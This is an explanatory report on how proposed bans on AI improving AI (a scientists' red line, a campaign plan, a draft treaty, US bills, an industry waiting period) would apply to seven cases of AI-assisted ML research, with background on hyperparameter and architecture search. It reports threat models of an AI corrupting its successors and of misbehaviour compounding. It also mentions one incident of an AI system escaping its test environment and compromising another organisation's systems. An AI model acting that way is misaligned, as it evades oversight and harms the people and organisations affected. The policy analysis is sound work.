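# Where AI-assisted machine learning research ends and prohibited AI self-improvement begins

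## How a model is built and where AI already takes part

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do work in building AI that people used to do. It ranges from tools that finish a programmer's line of code to a system that would design and train a better AI with nobody directing it. Because people worry about that kind of system, several bills and treaty drafts propose a ban on AI improving AI, meaning any rule that forbids using AI systems to make AI systems more capable. Anyone drafting such a ban has to account for how companies build models, and companies already use AI tools in nearly every step.

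### From raw text to a trained model

The models at issue are mostly large language models, programs that predict how a text continues. Each contains billions of parameters, numbers that determine its output and are adjusted during training. In training, the computer feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the actual token, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error, called the loss. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts well enough to answer questions and write programs. A further phase, post-training, turns it into a usable assistant.

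Before that run begins, a team has to choose the model's training data. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company, which publishes open models, built SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters. The company's test runs used a mixture of 70% educational web pages, 20% Python code and 10% mathematics. Intuition is a poor guide to the best mixture. For example, scientific preprints can make a small model worse because their style is so narrow, even though they seem like ideal training data.

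AI help with data is routine. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, describes classifiers and language models that filter the training text. In *DataOrchestra* (2026), a small model plans the cleaning of each document separately and other models carry out the plan. A planner with 4 billion parameters did slightly worse on average than one with 0.6 billion, so this kind of help does not require a powerful system. AI can also choose the data. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) tested this with agents, which are language models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. In the basic set-up, an agent picked 10,000 of 665,000 examples to train a model on images and text. The agents matched or beat the paper's human baselines.

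The architecture sets how many layers the network has, how wide they are, and how each draws on earlier parts of the text. Teams usually alter a design that already works, as the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, did with DeepSeek-V3. Researchers have also let programs propose and test architectures, a method called neural architecture search.

Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses and training does not learn. They include the learning rate, which governs how far each correction moves the parameters, and the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes between corrections. Trying many values at full scale would cost too much, so teams extrapolate from smaller models. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Alice AI team at Yandex, the Russian technology company, describes training models of about 5 and 10 billion parameters under different settings,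 fitting a surface to the resulting losses, and using it to predict the best learning rate for a model of 80 billion. Measuring the loss on different text changed the predicted rate from 0.00051 to 0.00082, and a preliminary run at a predicted rate became unstable in a way that the smaller models had not. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists automated hyperparameter tuning and architecture search among the weak loops of AI improving AI that are arguably already running. Fitting a surface is ordinary statistics, though, and software that picks the next setting to try from the results so far is only a step beyond it.

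The Yandex team also measured how much each kind of choice contributed. It trained four versions on 2 trillion tokens each, adding one change at a time. The average test score rose from 63.0 to 67.0 with the new data, then to 68.6 with the new architecture, and to 69.1 with the new hyperparameters. The team tried only one order, and another might have produced different gains for each change. Still, the largest gain came from data, which fits Hugging Face's experience that data curation influences the result more than anything except how quickly a team gets from one training run to the next.

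The training code must then be written. This software spreads one model across hundreds or thousands of chips and coordinates them. The core of Megatron-LM, a widely used framework, has 93,000 lines, and a subtle bug can ruin a training run without anyone noticing. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how AI took on more of this work. Engineers first copied short snippets from chatbots. From 2025, agents wrote and edited whole files, and now they also run the code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026.

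Most of the research consists of ablations, which are test runs that change only one thing. Hugging Face's standard ablation trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took eight graphics processors (GPUs) about a day and a half. The company ran more than a hundred ablations for SmolLM3. The ablations and debugging together used 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

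This kind of work suits agents because a computer can score the result. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) turns data filtering, reward design (writing the rule that scores a model's output in later training) and the tuning of training recipes into test tasks for agents, and describes them as jobs that organisations routinely give to research engineers. Anthropic tests each new Claude model on a smaller task of this kind, speeding up code that trains a small AI model without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as speedups of real training, since they depend on how inefficient the starting code is.

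Teams can't judge which experiment won by the loss alone. A model trained on Wikipedia gets a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages because encyclopedia prose is easier to predict, but it isn't necessarily more capable. So teams also build tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. For one of Yandex's tests, a language model extracted facts from encyclopedia articles and drafted questions and answers, human annotators checked them, and a language model then graded the candidate models' answers. AI therefore affects which candidate model the team chooses, an influence that is easy to overlook when counting lines of AI-written code.

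The last step is deciding whether to commit to the large run, which requires someone to judge which small-scale results to trust. For SmolLM3, the large run meant 384 GPUs for 30 days, and Hugging Face had to start over after a trillion tokens because of a problem the small tests had missed. According to Hugging Face, a change that hurts at small scale can safely be discarded, but one that helps may not help at full size.

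AI helps least at this stage, though its role is growing. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, showed its models the work up to that moment, and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model or the researcher proposed the better next step. The model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good move, the models won only about 20% of the time. The first set therefore overstates the models' ability, because it consists of human mistakes. According to Anthropic, people still largely decided which problems mattered and when to give up on an approach.

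Pretraining, the large training run itself, never involved many people. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3. A ban that depended on how much of this work people do would have little human labour to measure even without AI.

### Recursive self-improvement

The fear behind the proposals goes back to a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good, which *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

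The last step does not follow from the premises alone. Each improvement could be harder than the one before, even for a machine that designs better than people do, and the process would then slow down and stop. The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing assumption the proportionality thesis. It is the assumption that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that one can then design. Yudkowsky's paper treats whether anything like it holds as an open question, and economists have since put it into growth equations. The machine in Good's argument designs other machines and does not need to alter itself.

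Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the idea its narrower form. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, summarise it as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance on tasks. The entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, contrasts this with human progress. People have accumulated knowledge and tools for fifty thousand years, and each generation builds on the last, but nobody has yet rebuilt the brain that makes the discoveries. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a friend who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 interest every year. The friend gains the same amount each year, whereas compound interest would require putting the $500 back into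 bonds.

The term "recursive self-improvement" is now used more loosely. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares some thirty publications and finds differences large enough to matter for a law. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls this the "maximalist" version and distinguishes it from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of the AI companies. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term more broadly still, including cases where people do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fade. A ban based on Anthropic's definition would have forbidden nothing that the company was doing in mid-2026, while one based on Forethought's would have forbidden a good part of the work described above.

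A workable middle sense is a process in which AI improves AI and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. This keeps Yudkowsky's condition but allows people to take part. The condition is still hard to meet. Zhang and colleagues adopt a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that separates weak recursive self-improvement, in which a fixed method optimises performance and runs into diminishing returns, from the strong kind, in which the method of improvement itself gets better. They class architecture search as weak and hold that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong kind.

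People who want a ban because they fear a loss of control mostly worry that AI would progress too fast and that flaws would pass from one system to the next. Forethought's paper argues that faster progress would outrun safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between releases would also deprive society of the chance to learn from the harms of moderately capable systems. And one AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt every system built after it. Anthropic worries that, even without such intent, the rare misbehaviour in present models might compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the common concern as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can monitor, constrain and interrupt, but adds that a widening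 gap does not by itself show that control has become inadequate.

The opposing arguments are also serious. Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement may fizzle, since nobody knows how to scale up reliable evaluation as fast as the systems being evaluated. Anthropic points out that speeding up one part of a process moves the bottleneck elsewhere, as happened at the company itself when human code review became the new constraint. Neither point shows that the danger is absent, but both affect how much a ban would achieve, and so how much ordinary research it would be reasonable to give up for it.

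### Seven reference cases

Any proposed line has to give an answer for activities like these:

1. **Code autocompletion.** A programmer at an AI company types the start of a line and a language model suggests the rest.
2. **Hyperparameter search.** A program tries learning rates and similar settings, and uses the results to pick the next ones to try.
3. **Architecture search by a trained controller.** One neural network proposes designs for another, and learns from how well each design performs.
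4. **Training on AI-generated data or feedback.** A model writes the examples from which another model learns, or scores its answers during training.
5. **AI-written training code that a person reviews.** An agent writes the software for a training run, and an engineer reads it and approves it.
6. **An automated experiment loop.** Agents propose changes to a model, run the tests and report the scores. A person chooses which results to keep.
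7. **Autonomous construction of a successor.** An AI system designs and trains the next model, and no human makes a decision along the way.

Almost nobody would ban the first of these uses, and a ban that allowed the last would be pointless. Those in between are ordered only roughly by how much people delegate to AI. Architecture search automates the design of the network, but the controller may be a small program that can do nothing else. With AI-generated data, a person may make every decision, but the older model's output still directly shapes the newer model's parameters.

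A drafter also cannot simply exempt whatever looks like tooling. Anthropic observes that breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, a ban that begins just before the seventh case would leave most AI-driven progress untouched, while one that begins at the second would forbid methods that model builders have long treated as standard. The remaining questions are between which two cases the ban should begin and how anyone could tell which side of that line a given piece of work falls on.

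## What the proposed bans say

The bans on AI improving AI that people were debating in December 2026 are proposals. Their drafters have little in common and include scientists at a conference, a campaign group, a research institute, members of Congress and the head of an AI company. Several of the texts are only a sentence or two long, and some bills are public only in summary. Even a single sentence is enough to decide some of the seven reference cases, though, and the answer often depends on one small word.

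### The 2024 red line

The shortest text comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on several red lines for AI. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The participants added that this includes making new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

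A rule against a system improving "itself" might not cover a model that trains its successor, because the model never changes its own parameters. The addition in the 2024 wording covers this case, as long as the successor is at least about as capable as the model that trained it.

The red line also requires both human approval and human assistance. A company would still cross it if managers approved the autonomous construction of a successor but left the AI system to do all the work. The red line does not prohibit code autocompletion, hyperparameter search or the review of AI-written code, because people both make decisions and do some of the work.

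The automated experiment loop is harder to classify. Agents propose, write and test a change, and a person keeps or discards the result. That approval may not be enough to make the research AI-assisted. If it is, a company could comply by paying one employee to click through a list of results. If it isn't, the ban would forbid a way of working that AI companies were already moving towards in 2026.

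The words "be able to" are also odd. Read literally, they prohibit the capability itself, so a system that could improve itself without help would break the rule even if it never did so. A regulator would then have to test what each system could do if left alone. The scientists were stating a principle for governments to work out, and they may not have meant the wording so exactly.

### Found systems

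*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, is a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI vastly more powerful than people) for at least 20 years. One of its safety conditions is "No AIs improving other AIs". This is stricter than the red line because it applies even with human approval. It also avoids the problem with "itself", since a successor is clearly another AI.

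A reader on the forum where the plan was announced thought the condition wasn't worth including because it protected against few additional threats and would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. They preferred to keep the plan's other three conditions and rely more on rules that respond to danger as it appears.

The authors replied that they had already narrowed the condition to "found systems", meaning AI systems found by mathematical optimisation rather than AI or other code written by people. They argued that this left most innocuous software unaffected and restricted only a very small subset of AI activity. The reader then asked whether the definition would still cover nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, since training finds the parameters of such systems by optimisation. If so, the reader thought, the condition was still fairly onerous.

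Every language model is a found system, and so is nearly everything else that people now call AI. The definition still excludes most uses of AI, since most people who use ChatGPT are not improving an AI with it, but that is because of the word "improving" and has little to do with "found". The definition helps mainly by exempting simple hand-written tools, including a program that searches for better hyperparameters.

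Among the reference cases, the condition clearly covers architecture search by a trained controller and training on AI-generated data, because in both, one trained network directly shapes another. It is less clear how the condition applies to writing code. If a language model improves AI whenever it helps to write training software, the condition forbids autocompletion at an AI company, along with much of the coding that Claude does at Anthropic. Allowing those uses would require a further rule about human review, which the definition of found systems doesn't include.

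Another reader thought the plan's main weakness was enforcement. Regulators can monitor large data centres, but doing so doesn't easily stop people from improving the algorithms.

### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would cap the computation that anyone may use to train a model and directly restrict research on algorithms that achieve more with the same computation.

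The drafters regard both the cap and the limits on research as necessary. They cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, and that the transformer architecture alone cut it 7.2-fold. With only a cap, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous.

The caps count floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps of training. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. Runs between 10²² FLOP and the caps would need written approval from both United States and Chinese inspectors, who would have access to all the code and data. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would have been illegal. SmolLM3, a small model trained for a month on 384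 GPUs, took at most just under 10²⁴ FLOP by the drafters' conversion rate, so it would have needed approval from both governments.

On the software side, Article VIII restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or dramatically reduce the computation required. It also restricts research on methods that would help developers escape monitoring, such as spreading one training run over many small sites. A technical body would sort this research into Controlled Research, which may continue under monitoring, and Banned Research, which must stop. Nobody could fund, teach, publish or host Banned Research.

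Article VIII applies equally to research done by people and by AI systems. Even a person working with pencil and paper could violate it. An automated experiment loop that improves a model for reading medical scans is legal, because the treaty permits and even encourages research on specific applications. Using the same loop to improve a general language model is probably illegal, and so is the same work by human researchers. The drafters thus avoid having to work out how much of an improvement is due to AI, but they also stop a lot of human research, and they acknowledge that stopping research is normally a bad idea.

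The treaty would also limit training runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list. It defines techniques broadly, including architectures, the algorithms that adjust parameters, and the selection and generation of data. A new design found by architecture search or a new way of generating training text would therefore have to be added to the list before such a run could use it. Prompting is not covered because it doesn't change a model's parameters.

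An approved list is easier to apply than a general ban because an inspector can compare the training code with the list without judging how important an innovation is. Someone still has to decide how finely to divide techniques. For example, a new mixture of web pages and code in the training data could count as a new technique or as an approved one with different settings. The technical body would approve in advance a set of small modifications allowed during a run.

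The words "significantly" and "dramatically" leave a similar gap. In their notes on Article VIII, the drafters write that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, which is broader than the article itself. A 1% saving in computation would probably be legal under the article but not under the notes.

The drafters' remedy is to put officials in charge of the boundary. A research division would interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions and change the definitions as the field changes. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could move the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's executive council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. The precedent is American nuclear secrecy, under which information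 on certain topics is secret from the moment someone produces it and an agency rules on everyday cases. This arrangement suits a field that changes quickly, but a researcher could not tell from the treaty alone whether next month's project would be legal.

The same body could grant exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considered safe. Some exempt runs could exceed the 10²⁴ cap.

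The treaty's focus on monitoring training, while letting people keep running the models they already have, is now dated in an important way. In August 2025, the drafters did not think it was obvious that running existing AI could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. They warned that it is much harder to check whether a running model is doing dangerous research than whether someone is training a new one. They also wrote that AI able to automate a substantial part of AI development would need controls on its use as well as its training. Given how much of Anthropic's code Claude now writes, AI is either close to that stage or already there.

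Their plan for detecting illegal research relies heavily on interviewing researchers and tracking their employment, which is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. But interviews would reveal less if AI agents did most of the research.

### Bills in Washington and Sacramento

American legislators took up the subject in the second half of 2026, in much less detail. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, came closest to a plain ban on self-improvement. In late September, Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Khanna planned to introduce a Human Control Over AI Act and had given CNBC a summary. As of early December, there was no news that he had introduced it.

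As Stan describes the summary, the act would ban models that recursively self-improve, or that alter their basic goals, their containment or the means of shutting them down "on their own". The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors would work inside each leading company. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

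The scope of the bill depends on what "recursively self-improve" would mean in it. Under Anthropic's narrow definition, only the last reference case might be prohibited. Under Forethought's broad one, an AI company would need a licence for much of its ordinary research. The phrase "on their own" might narrow the ban, but it may apply only to the part about objectives and shutdown controls. A journalist's paraphrase of a summary isn't enough to tell which reading is right, and a court would need the statute itself to decide.

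A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead ban a kind of system, no matter how people or machines built it. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September 2026. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that Sanders unveiled it on 23 September.

Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* gives two definitions of artificial superintelligence, and the act would ban any system that meets either. The first covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Companies that violated the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals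 would face up to 20 years in prison.

None of the seven reference cases is illegal in itself under this wording. An AI system could legally design its successor without any human decision if the successor turned out weak enough, while a team working entirely without AI could break the law. That may be the right result for someone whose main fear is superintelligence. But the wording does much less about a self-improvement loop that is speeding up and has not yet produced a forbidden system.

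The threshold is also lower than the word "superintelligence" suggests, because a system only has to match people. The strongest models of late 2026 already match or exceed most people on a wide range of cognitive tasks, so a prosecutor could argue that products now on sale qualify.

Developers would also face a practical problem, because they can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but chose to limit computation because of this problem. Their treaty presumes that anyone who trains beyond its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the finished model can do.

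A second, broader part of the Sanders–Casar bill would pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had rules and a review process running. The summary doesn't define "advanced". During the pause, all seven reference cases would stop at any company whose work counted as advanced, because the development they support would stop. This clause doesn't mention AI improving AI, but it would restrict it more than any other part of the bill.

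A California state legislator introduced a package of bills on 7 December that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The package also covers human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. Three days earlier, Senator Josh Becker's office had announced legislation to keep AI safety in step with innovation, which may be the same package (*Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*). The scope of the moratorium will depend on the definition of "self-improving".

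### Measuring and waiting

Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act a month after an AI system broke out of its testing environment and compromised another organisation's systems. The bill provides for monitoring but forbids nothing. According to Whitesides's office, in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, would track how well AI systems research and develop later models on their own. It would test each leading model for that ability before release. It could also request companies' internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of the work completed without human review.

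That last item comes closer to a measurable boundary than anything else in the American texts. It separates AI-written code that an engineer reads from code that nobody reads, and a company can at least try to count both. Rough figures are also more tolerable in a report than in a ban. An estimate that is ten percentage points off would slightly misinform an official, but under a ban it could put a law-abiding company over the limit. However, the power to request figures is tied to testing agreements between companies and the government, so a company without one might not have to supply any.

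The two representatives were responding to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to Whitesides's office. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not propose a prohibition, and the tools would be useful only if governments later agreed on what to slow.

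Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed one possible restriction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. A company with a model much stronger than its predecessors would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using that model to help build the next one. He would combine this with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

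The rule distinguishes between models, while most of the other texts distinguish between kinds of work. During the wait, a company could keep using its older model for everything from autocompletion to automated experiments, but it could not use the new model for any of this work. Companies know which model handles which request, so an inspector could check compliance from usage logs without judging how much a person contributed. The wait would also limit how fast improvements could compound. If each much stronger model helps build the next and each step takes at least 60 to 90 days, there can be no more than about four to six steps a year.

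The rule would still have two gaps. The wait would never begin if a company released a series of models, each only somewhat stronger than the last. After a wait ended, the rule would not limit how the new model helped, so letting it build a successor autonomously would be legal unless the government used its separate power to block the training.

The table compares the texts on the reference cases.

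| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Cases clearly restricted | Cases that depend on the wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red line of the International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists' statement | Autonomous successor | Automated experiment loop |
| *A Narrow Path* | Campaign group's plan | Architecture search by a controller, AI-generated data, automated experiment loop, autonomous successor | Autocompletion, hyperparameter search, reviewed code |
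| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Draft | None by type of activity | All seven, depending on what the research achieves and the size of the run |
| Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act | Planned | None beyond doubt | Autonomous successor on a narrow reading, most of the others on a broad one |
| Bill by Sanders and Casar | Introduced | None by type of activity | All seven during the pause, if the work counts as "advanced" |
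| Whitesides–Harrigan bill | Introduced | None | None |
| Amodei's waiting period | Proposed | Any help from the new model, for 60 to 90 days | Whether the new model is "much stronger" |

### Improve, itself, approval, assistance

The missing definitions partly reflect a lack of agreement among experts. The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit policy group, notes in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* that there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. It expects self-improvement to arrive gradually, through gains in models, their tools and the software that connects agents. Krystal Jackson, its director for AI security research, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because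 the same model can complete an engineer's line of code or run experiments on its own, and a law based only on the model would treat the two alike.

"Improve" is the vaguest of the terms. The Institute for Security and Technology requires a change that makes a system "meaningfully more capable", and the draft treaty requires a significant increase, but neither sets a numerical threshold. In the Yandex team's experiment, the new hyperparameters added half a point to the average test score, an improvement that few people would call meaningful. When Claude makes training code run faster, the resulting model may be cheaper to train but no more capable. The treaty covers large savings of this kind, but a ban that mentions only capability would not. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests also improves it, though no drafter wants to forbid that.

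Bans on self-improvement also need to define "itself". When Claude works on training code at Anthropic, it helps produce a different model with the same family name rather than rewriting its own parameters. The scientists' 2024 wording expressly includes such successors, but the published summary of Khanna's bill leaves the question open. Even the scientists' wording covers only what a system makes, so two companies could still each use the other's model to improve their own.

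The term "recursive self-improvement" can also mislead in political appeals. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026), speaking for the think tank Future of Life Institute, urged countries to make companies "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement". A company can only limit something it is already using, and none yet uses the fully autonomous process that Anthropic has in mind, so Brakel must mean something broader.

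The proposals also differ on who must give approval. Under the 2024 red line, it can be any human. Khanna's bill requires approval from a federal agency, and the treaty requires it from inspectors from two rival governments who have access to the code. The scope of approval varies just as much, and could be a single change to a program, a whole training run, or a standing policy under which an AI system makes thousands of changes that nobody looks at. An engineer who accepts a suggestion and a board that authorises a year of autonomous research have both given explicit approval.

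Only the 2024 red line uses the word "assistance", which could make the rule either empty or very strict. People build the data centres, pay for the electricity and start the program. If that counts as assistance, every AI system has it, even one that designs and trains its successor alone, and no company could ever cross the line. If assistance means contributing to the ideas, someone must decide how much of an idea has to come from a person. Patent offices face much the same problem when an inventor has used AI.

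## Hyperparameter and architecture search

Programs that improve machine learning systems are much older than the proposals to ban them. Hyperparameter search and architecture search, the second and third reference cases, both predate today's chatbots. Their methods are also simple enough to follow step by step, so they are a good first test for any rule against AI improving AI.

### Fitting a model of the score

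Grid search is the crudest way to choose hyperparameters. It trains a model with every combination of a few listed values for each setting and keeps the best. In *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012) repeated an earlier team's grid search for a program that finds topics in documents. The search covered only three settings but needed 288 training runs of five to ten hours each.

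Snoek and colleagues found better settings in a fraction of the runs with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next run. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train with a few settings and record the error of each.
2. Fit a statistical model to the results, usually a Gaussian process. For any untried setting x, this model gives a predicted error μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is larger further away from the settings already tried.
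3. Calculate the expected improvement of each untried setting. This is the average amount by which it would beat the best error so far, counting a worse result as zero.
4. Train with the setting that has the highest expected improvement, add the result to the record and return to step 2.

If b is the best error so far, the expected improvement is

EI(x) = σ(x) × [γ(x) × Φ(γ(x)) + φ(γ(x))], where γ(x) = (b − μ(x)) / σ(x).

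Φ(γ) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below γ, and φ(γ) is the height of the bell curve at γ.

Suppose that learning rates of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 gave errors of 26%, 20% and 24%, so b, the lowest error so far, is 20%. For a learning rate of 0.0012, close to the best trial, the model predicts an error of 19.8% with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. γ, the predicted improvement divided by the uncertainty, is then 0.5, and the expected improvement is 0.28 points. For 0.004, in the gap between two trials, the model predicts 20.5% with an uncertainty of 2 points, so γ is −0.25 and the expected improvement is 0.57 points. The program tries 0.004, even though the model predicts a higher error there, because the prediction is so uncertain that a large gain is possible.

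If the error at 0.004 turns out to be 19%, the program refits the model, which might now predict 19.7% at 0.0012 with an uncertainty of 0.3 points. The expected improvement at 0.0012 then drops to 0.001 points, and the search moves on to other values.

Snoek and colleagues also tuned nine hyperparameters of a small network that sorts images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures. A human expert had reached an error of 18%, and the program reached 14.98%, partly by choosing a learning rate about a hundred times smaller than the expert's. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, could not reproduce the result even after Snoek's team sent them the winning settings. Their own best settings gave 17.0% on the same network, and another automated search gave 17.2%, so the program probably beat the expert by only about one percentage point.

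### Stopping bad runs early

Standard Bayesian optimisation trains every candidate to the end, which wastes computation on settings that are obviously bad. Successive halving avoids this. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, start many runs at once, train each for a short time, discard the worse half and repeat until one remains. With n settings there are log₂ n rounds (rounded up). Each round gets an equal share of the total budget, which the surviving runs divide equally. With 16 settings and a budget of 1,600 units of training, the schedule is:

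| Round | Settings still running | Further units for each | Units spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 25 | 400 |
| 2 | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| 3 | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| 4 | 2 | 200 | 400 |

The winning setting has trained for 375 units by the end. An equal split of the budget across all 16 settings would have given each only 100.

The first round may eliminate good settings that start slowly. Li and colleagues' method, Hyperband, reduces this risk by running several schedules that differ in how early they cut settings. In one of their examples, the most aggressive schedule starts 81 settings and keeps the best third each time, leaving 27, then 9, then 3, then 1. The most cautious one trains five settings in full. Hyperband found good settings 5 to 30 times faster than popular Bayesian methods on a variety of problems, though the Bayesian methods did about as well on one set of house-number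 images.

Hyperband picks its candidates at random from ranges set by a person. No part of the program learns, so it would be hard to call it an AI. Yet it does the same job as Bayesian optimisation, often faster.

### Searching for designs

Architecture search applies the same idea to the network's design. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) started the modern form of it at Google. In this method, one neural network, the controller, designed others. For each layer of an image classifier, the controller picked the height, width and number of the filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across the image. The system then built and trained this "child" network and measured its accuracy on 5,000 images not used to train it.

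Each child's accuracy served as a reward. The training procedure adjusted the controller's parameters to make similar designs more likely when a child scored above the running average of earlier children, and less likely when it scored below. After 12,800 children, Zoph and Le took the best design, tuned its learning rate and a few other settings by grid search, and trained it fully.

Zoph and Le's best network had an error of 3.65% on CIFAR-10. That was 0.09 points better than the best earlier network of a similar type, but a human design called DenseNet had already reached 3.46%. So the controller roughly matched human experts on a small problem, using a great deal of compute. Zoph and Le trained 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs. This took two weeks according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), or 28 days according to the survey *AutoML* (2019), so the total was between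 11,200 and 22,400 GPU-days. Hugging Face's main run for SmolLM3 took 11,520 GPU-days, though on much faster chips.

A method called ENAS cut the time for a search to about ten hours on one GPU by letting the candidate networks share trained parameters, so that each one no longer had to train from scratch. *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) described a search that took that long and produced a design with an error of 2.82%. The GPU time for a search had fallen by a factor of at least 60,000 in about three years, partly because chips improved. An inspector could have spotted Zoph and Le's 800 GPUs, but nobody could police a four-hour job on a single chip. Such a job is also far too small to need permission under the draft treaty, whose lowest threshold is 10²² FLOP.

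Architecture search still relied on building blocks that people had invented. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove this dependence in *AutoML-Zero*. Their program searched for entire learning algorithms, written with 65 mathematical operations of the kind students learn by the end of high school. It kept a population of candidate algorithms, all empty at first. In each cycle it drew a few at random, copied the best, made a random change to the copy and deleted the oldest algorithm in the population.

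Good algorithms are extremely rare in such a space. Even for a trivial task, only about one in 10¹² programs might work, so a processor core testing 10,000 programs a second would need about three years to find one by chance. Evolutionary search did much better. It rediscovered small neural networks and the standard method of training them, then found techniques that researchers already used, such as averaging a network's parameters over the course of training. When training data was scarce, it found something like dropout, a common way to stop a network from memorising its examples.

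### Why the gains level off

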